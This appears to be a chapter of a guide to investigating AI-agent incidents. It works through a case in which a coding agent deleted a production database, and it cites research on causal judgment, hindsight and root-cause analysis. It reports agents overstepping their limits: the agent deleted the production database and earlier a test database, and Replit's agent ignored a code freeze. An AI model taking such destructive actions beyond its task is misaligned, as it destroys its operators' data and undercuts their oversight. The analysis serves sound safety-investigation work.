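Suppose the investigators of the lost database learn that the engineer had no permission to use the agent for maintenance. This doesn't change how much difference a gate would have made. But readers will probably give the missing gate less weight, and the investigators may move it to a line near the end. They can check for this by asking whether any entry under "Made a difference?" would change if the company's rules had been different. None should, because the formula for the failure doesn't include the rules.

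#### When breaking a rule lowers the rating

The effect of norms depends on how the factors combine. Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, suggest that people imagine a situation many times over, including a factor C more often the more normal it is. When they imagine the situation without C, they check whether the outcome disappears. When they imagine it with C, they check whether C would have been enough. If the only other factor is A, and P stands for how often people imagine something happening, this gives:

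- *Both factors needed:* strength of C = 1 − P(C) + P(C) × P(A)
- *Either factor enough:* strength of C = P(C)

If P(A) is 0.5 and C becomes less normal, with P(C) dropping from 0.9 to 0.1, C's causal strength rises from 0.55 to 0.95 when the outcome needs both A and C. It falls from 0.9 to 0.1 when either factor alone would be enough.

Icard and colleagues confirmed with 426 participants that breaking a rule can either raise or lower a person's causal rating. When an outcome needed both Billy and Suzy, breaking a rule raised Billy's rating from 3.37 to 5.61. When either of them would have been enough, it lowered his rating from 4.18 to 3.25. The drop would be hard to explain if participants were really rating blame, since they considered him less of a cause when he behaved worse.

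The missing alert and the missing responder have this second structure, because either absence alone would have left the deletion running. The company's monitoring plan required the alert, so if people judge absences as they judge Billy, they might see the missing alert as less of a cause than if no plan had mentioned it. This is a guess, because Icard and colleagues tested events and not missing safeguards, but it is another reason to fill in the second column from the formula rather than from anyone's impression.

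#### A defence of looking at norms

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that the habit is useful, not mistaken, because it directs attention to what one should change. In another of their examples, Lauren's job is to oil a factory's machines, but she forgets and a machine breaks down. People agree that Lauren caused the breakdown (3.34 on a scale from 0 to 6) but not that her colleague Jane did (0.37), although Jane could have oiled it too. Making Lauren do her job is a better remedy than having Jane do it, because Jane might neglect her own work and the two would have to keep checking with each other.

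They add that correcting something unusual tends to work in other cases as well, while leaving it in place and compensating for it may work only once. If either stopping something bad or giving up something good would prevent a harm, it is better to stop the bad thing.

This works well for the agent's credential. The access policy already limits each account to what its task needs, and enforcing it is simpler than keeping the broad credential and paying somebody to monitor it. It works less well where nobody has written a norm yet, which is common with AI agents. The only norm for the missing gate was an engineer's note from March. An investigator who looks for broken rules will find the command and the credential first, although a gate with monthly tests could prevent more losses than a narrower credential.

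### Underrating the removal of a safeguard

Mike knocks against a bottle in a crowded bar. Jack is about to catch it when Peter bumps into him, and the bottle falls and spills. Peter's bump is a double prevention, like the engineer's decision to switch off the alert at 13:30. The spill depended equally on Mike and Peter, but people agree more strongly that Mike caused it. In the baseline version used in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* (O'Neill, Henne and colleagues, 2025), average agreement that each man's knock caused the spill was 0.80 for Mike and 0.44 for Peter, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Double Prevention, Causal Judgments, and Counterfactuals* (Henne and O'Neill, 2022) had already confirmed the difference in four main experiments and three supplementary ones.

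How people think about an event also affects what they identify as its cause. *Causal–explanatory pluralism* (Lombrozo, 2010) found that when people consider what an event was for, they judge a possible cause mainly by whether the outcome depended on it. When they consider how the event came about mechanically, they also look for a physical connection between the cause and the outcome. An investigator reading a command log is thinking about mechanisms, so she may be especially likely to overlook whoever muted the alert.

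O'Neill and colleagues also found that the gap depends on how normal the blocked safeguard was. When Jack was a skilled juggler who could easily reach the bottle, the ratings were 0.69 for Mike and 0.60 for Peter. When Jack was slow and the bottle was hard to reach, they were 0.80 for Mike and 0.53 for Peter. In a second experiment, 2,086 people each read one of five other stories. In one story, an office worker gets tired after paperwork because a barista secretly gave him decaffeinated coffee. If he drank coffee every day, people tended to rate the barista higher than the paperwork. Across the five stories, the person who blocked a routine safeguard averaged 0.82 and the direct cause averaged 0.67. The evidence for that average reversal is weak because the stories differed a good deal, but four of the five showed it strongly.

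If a company switches off an alert it has run for a year, readers will probably see that this mattered. They may not see it if the alert was only a week old, even though the loss depended just as much on switching it off.

Nobody removes a gate that never existed, so a missing gate has no counterpart to Peter. A related bias applies, the *action effect*, which *A counterfactual explanation for the action effect in causal judgment* (Henne, Niemi and colleagues, 2019) describes as a tendency to judge actions more causal than inactions. People would therefore tend to judge the agent's action more causal than the company's omission of the gate.

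Henne and O'Neill found that the preference for the direct cause shrank when they prompted people to imagine events without the double preventer. Investigators can prompt themselves in the same way by writing a full but-for sentence for each safeguard before they discuss which factors mattered most. An example is "If the alert had stayed on, the responder would have seen it by 14:06 and could have cancelled the deletion." In the report, that sentence belongs next to the trigger, not in an appendix.

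### Recommendations written as causes

A team that has wanted an AI monitor for a year will be tempted to find that "the lack of an AI monitor" caused the loss. One sign of this is a recommendation that merely reverses the stated cause, as in "There was no monitor; install a monitor." This wording isn't proof, since a sound finding about the gate could be worded the same way, but it is a reason to ask what evidence the team had for its finding.

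In *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher and former airline pilot, criticises findings that people "failed to" do something or "should have" done it. These findings describe events that did not happen, and Dekker argues that they can't explain what people did or why it made sense to them at the time.

Taken strictly, this would also rule out the but-for test, which goes too far. "A gate would have held the command" is relevant to why the company lost its database. But Dekker is right about the question of why there was no gate, because "The company failed to build one" only repeats that it was missing. To answer that question, the investigators have to find out what the managers knew. In this case, the notes about the test database never reached them.

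The choice of method can determine a recommendation before anyone has looked at the evidence. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight accident-investigation manuals. Every manual assumed some model of how accidents happen, and the causes investigators found reflected that model. Those causes then typically became the list of things to fix. An AI company whose incident form has a box for "monitoring gaps" but none for "staffing" will find many monitoring gaps, and will add a missing alert without discovering that nobody was on the rota. A free-text box and a second method, such as drawing the control structure, would make that less likely.

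#### Hindsight

Knowing the outcome also affects what investigators think people should have done. Caplan, Posner and Cheney tested this in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in 21 real cases of harm to patients. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing the harm from temporary to permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the opposite change raised it by 28 points.

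Hindsight is most likely to distort the "Expected to be otherwise?" column. After a database is lost, an engineer's remark in March about the gate looks like an urgent warning, but at the time it may have been the ninth of twelve items on a list. The investigators could show the notes, with the full list, to a colleague who doesn't know about the deletion and ask which items need action this month. If the colleague doesn't pick the gate, the remark is weaker evidence of a known danger than it seemed.

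### Stopping at a convenient factor

For *What you find is not always what you fix* (2010), Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel interviewed 22 accident investigators in Sweden to learn how they decide where to stop an investigation. Many investigations stopped at "preventable causes", the level at which a practical remedy was already available. The paper attributes this mostly to the investigators' working conditions, and less to flawed thinking. For example, an investigator with two weeks, a form to fill in and no authority over other departments will reasonably stop at causes within her own department.

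This is a sensible way to get repairs made quickly, but the resulting statistics are a poor guide to what generally goes wrong because they omit causes without a ready remedy.

The problem is greatest when a developer investigates itself. If the maker of the coding agent writes the report on the lost database, it will find that the customer gave the agent too broad a credential, whereas the customer would find that the model misread a simple instruction. Both findings are true, but each report leaves out the cause its writer could fix. Anthropic's July account similarly put more weight on the test environment than on the model, though the company later corrected it, which did some harm to its reputation.

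A self-investigation isn't worthless for that reason. The developer has the transcripts, the model and the people who know how both work. What helps is a rule about the stopping point:

- For each branch of the Why-Because graph, the investigators write down the last "why" they answered and the next one they didn't.
- They give the reason for stopping, such as "no evidence", "outside our access", or "we already had a repair".
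- Someone outside the company picks at least one of those branches and follows it a step further.

The last point matters most when investigators end a branch because they already have a repair. In the database case, they might stop at the missing alert because turning it on takes one click. An outsider who asks why the alert was off could find that three other databases have no alert either.

### When investigators disagree

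Two competent investigators can read the same evidence and file it under different headings. Researchers have studied this most for HFACS, with its four levels of causes. They often report *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa's correction for chance agreement can be large. Suppose two coders each apply the category "poor supervision" to a tenth of all accidents. They would agree by chance on 82% of accidents (0.9² + 0.1²), mainly those to which neither applies the category. If they agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

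Li and Harris (2006) had 523 Taiwanese air force accidents coded under HFACS. Across the categories, agreement between coders ranged from 72.3% to 96.4% and kappa from 0.44 to 0.83, which is moderate to very good by the usual rules of thumb. Ergai and colleagues (2016) gave 95 causal factors from real accidents to 125 safety professionals who had just taken a two-day course in HFACS. The coders agreed better on which of the four levels a factor belonged to than on which of the 19 categories. Olsen and Shorrock (2010) tested an Australian military version of HFACS with air traffic controllers and found low agreement between coders, and also between a coder's first and second attempts at the same incident.

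These results suggest that a company should trust its totals for broad levels more than those for narrow categories. They don't settle whether HFACS is reliable, because the coders, the training and the versions of the scheme all differed. Coders in a study like Ergai's also start from a list of factors that somebody else extracted, while real investigators also disagree about what belongs on the list.

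There is less evidence on AI failures. The experts who labelled the Who&When transcripts were sometimes unsure of their labels too, and they looked only for the agent and step responsible for each failure, not for missing safeguards.

Two investigators can fill in the role and label columns separately, from the same evidence, and report any differences instead of a kappa, which would be meaningless with five factors. If one calls the alert "missing" and the other "switched off", they probably disagree about a fact, such as whether anybody ever turned it on, and can check the settings log. If they agree on all the facts but still choose different labels, the scheme's definition is unclear, and arguing about the database won't resolve the difference.

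### Good findings, weak remedies

Even a correct finding may lead to a repair that does little. *Our current approach to root cause analysis* (Kellogg et al., 2017) reviewed 302 root-cause analyses from eight years at a large American teaching hospital. The hospital's teams proposed solutions in only 106 of them. Of the 731 solutions, 20% were training, 19.6% were changes to a process and 15.2% were reinforcement of an existing policy. Several types of event kept recurring even though the hospital had analysed them before.

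An Australian study found much the same on a larger scale. Hibbert and colleagues (2018) rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 root-cause analyses in the state of Victoria. They classed 8% as strong, 44% as medium and 48% as weak. In 72% of the analyses, the team made no strong recommendation.

Ratings of this kind come from a hierarchy that the US Department of Veterans Affairs developed and the National Patient Safety Foundation included in its 2015 guide *RCA²*. The strongest actions change equipment or surroundings to make the error difficult or impossible. Extra staff and better software rank in the middle, and training, warnings and new policies rank lowest. Strong actions are meant to work without people having to remember something. But the hierarchy ranks actions by type, so neither study measured whether any particular recommendation prevented harm. Training can be the right fix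 if people didn't know how to do something.

Teams have understandable reasons for choosing weak actions. A training session is cheap, needs nobody else's budget and can be over by Friday.

Adding a line such as "Never delete production data" to an AI agent's system prompt is like giving staff a reminder. The line is easy to add and may well help, but an agent can misread or ignore it, as Replit's agent did with the code freeze. It is also hard to check that the line works without hundreds of reruns, which are unnecessary if the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete anything.

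An approval gate is harder to classify. The software is a strong action, because a command can't run until someone confirms it. The person who confirms is a double check, which *RCA²* counts as weak. If a tired reviewer receives two hundred requests a day, the gate will mostly function as a weak action.

### Rewriting a finding

Suppose the company's first draft reads like this:

> Root cause: The AI agent went rogue and deleted the production database because the platform team failed to provide adequate oversight. A monitor would have prevented the incident. Staff have been reminded to supervise AI agents at all times.

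The passage contains nearly every error described above. "Went rogue" suggests a motive that no one has established, and a misread instruction is a more likely explanation. "Failed to provide adequate oversight" blames a team without naming a safeguard, so no one can test the claim. The sentence about the monitor is false as written, because an alert would have changed nothing with nobody on call. It may have been included because somebody wanted a monitor. The passage doesn't mention the credential or the gate, and the remedy it proposes is only a reminder.

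With the completed record beside them, the investigators can write this instead:

> An engineer asked the coding agent to free disk space. At 14:05 the agent issued a command to delete the production database, and the hosting platform finished the deletion at 14:12. In 50 reruns of the task, the agent issued the same command 4 times. We do not know why it did so in the original run. The agent's credential allowed the deletion, although its task did not need that access. The company issues credentials for a whole project, not for each task. With a read-only credential this command would have failed, but we have not tested whether the agent would then have found another. The company had no approval gate for delete commands. An engineer proposed one in March, after the agent deleted a test database, but her notes did not reach the managers. We reran the task 50 times in a copy of the second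 site, which has a gate, and the agent issued the command 4 times and deleted nothing. According to the approval logs, reviewers nearly always refuse such commands. A gate would probably have prevented the loss (a likelihood of at least two in three). The deletion alert had never been on, because the employee who set up the monitoring assumed that the platform sent its own. Nobody was on call, and we could not establish why. Neither an alert nor a responder alone would have saved the database. We roughly estimate that together they would have had an even chance of saving it. The company will put a gate on every known route to the database, including the old script that skips approval, and test it monthly. It will issue credentials that expire with each task. It will turn on the alert and start an on-call rota on the same day. After three months, an engineer from outside the team will send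 a harmless delete command by each route and report whether the gate stopped it.

A separate document deals with responsibility:

> The access policy makes the platform team responsible for credentials. The company had not assigned the gate, the alert or the rota to anyone. Someone outside both teams will lead a review of who should have assigned them. The reviewers will first hear from the people concerned.

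The new finding is much longer, and in two of its sentences the investigators admit that they don't know something. Those sentences are worth keeping, because a reader who learns that no one could explain the empty rota knows where to look next. The phrase "inadequate oversight" would lead the reader to assume that somebody had already looked.

Each action also corresponds to a factor the investigators tested. If the company later drops the rota to save money, anyone who reads the finding can see that this effectively switches off the alert too.

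Keeping responsibility in a separate statement also helps the next investigation, because the engineer who wrote the March notes and the employee who set up the monitoring will speak more freely if the last report didn't name them as causes.

Customers and journalists will want a single sentence, and the company can give them one that covers both the trigger and the missing safeguards: "Our coding agent deleted the database while clearing disk space, using access it did not need, and we did not require a person to approve the deletion."
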